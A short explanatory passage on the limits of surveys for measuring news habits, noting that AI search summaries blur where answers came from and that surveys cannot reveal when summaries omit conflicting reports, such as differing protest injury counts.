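Surveys are reasonable evidence about attitudes and about large differences between groups, such as younger and older adults. They are weaker evidence about habits, because people forget small actions and, as the Reuters Institute warns, some may give the answer they think sounds responsible. AI summaries in search results make reports of habits even less reliable, because a person may not remember whether an answer came from a model or from a newspaper's page.

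Survey questions cannot measure how often summaries leave out conflicts between outlets. If a pollster asked people who had read a summary of the protest without the two conflicting injury counts whether it left out anything important, most would have no reason to think so, and their honest answers would make the summary look complete. The pollster would need to know which summary each person had read, what the cited articles contained, and whether the person had opened any of them. Researchers could get this information by combining volunteers' browsing records with saved copies of the answers they saw.
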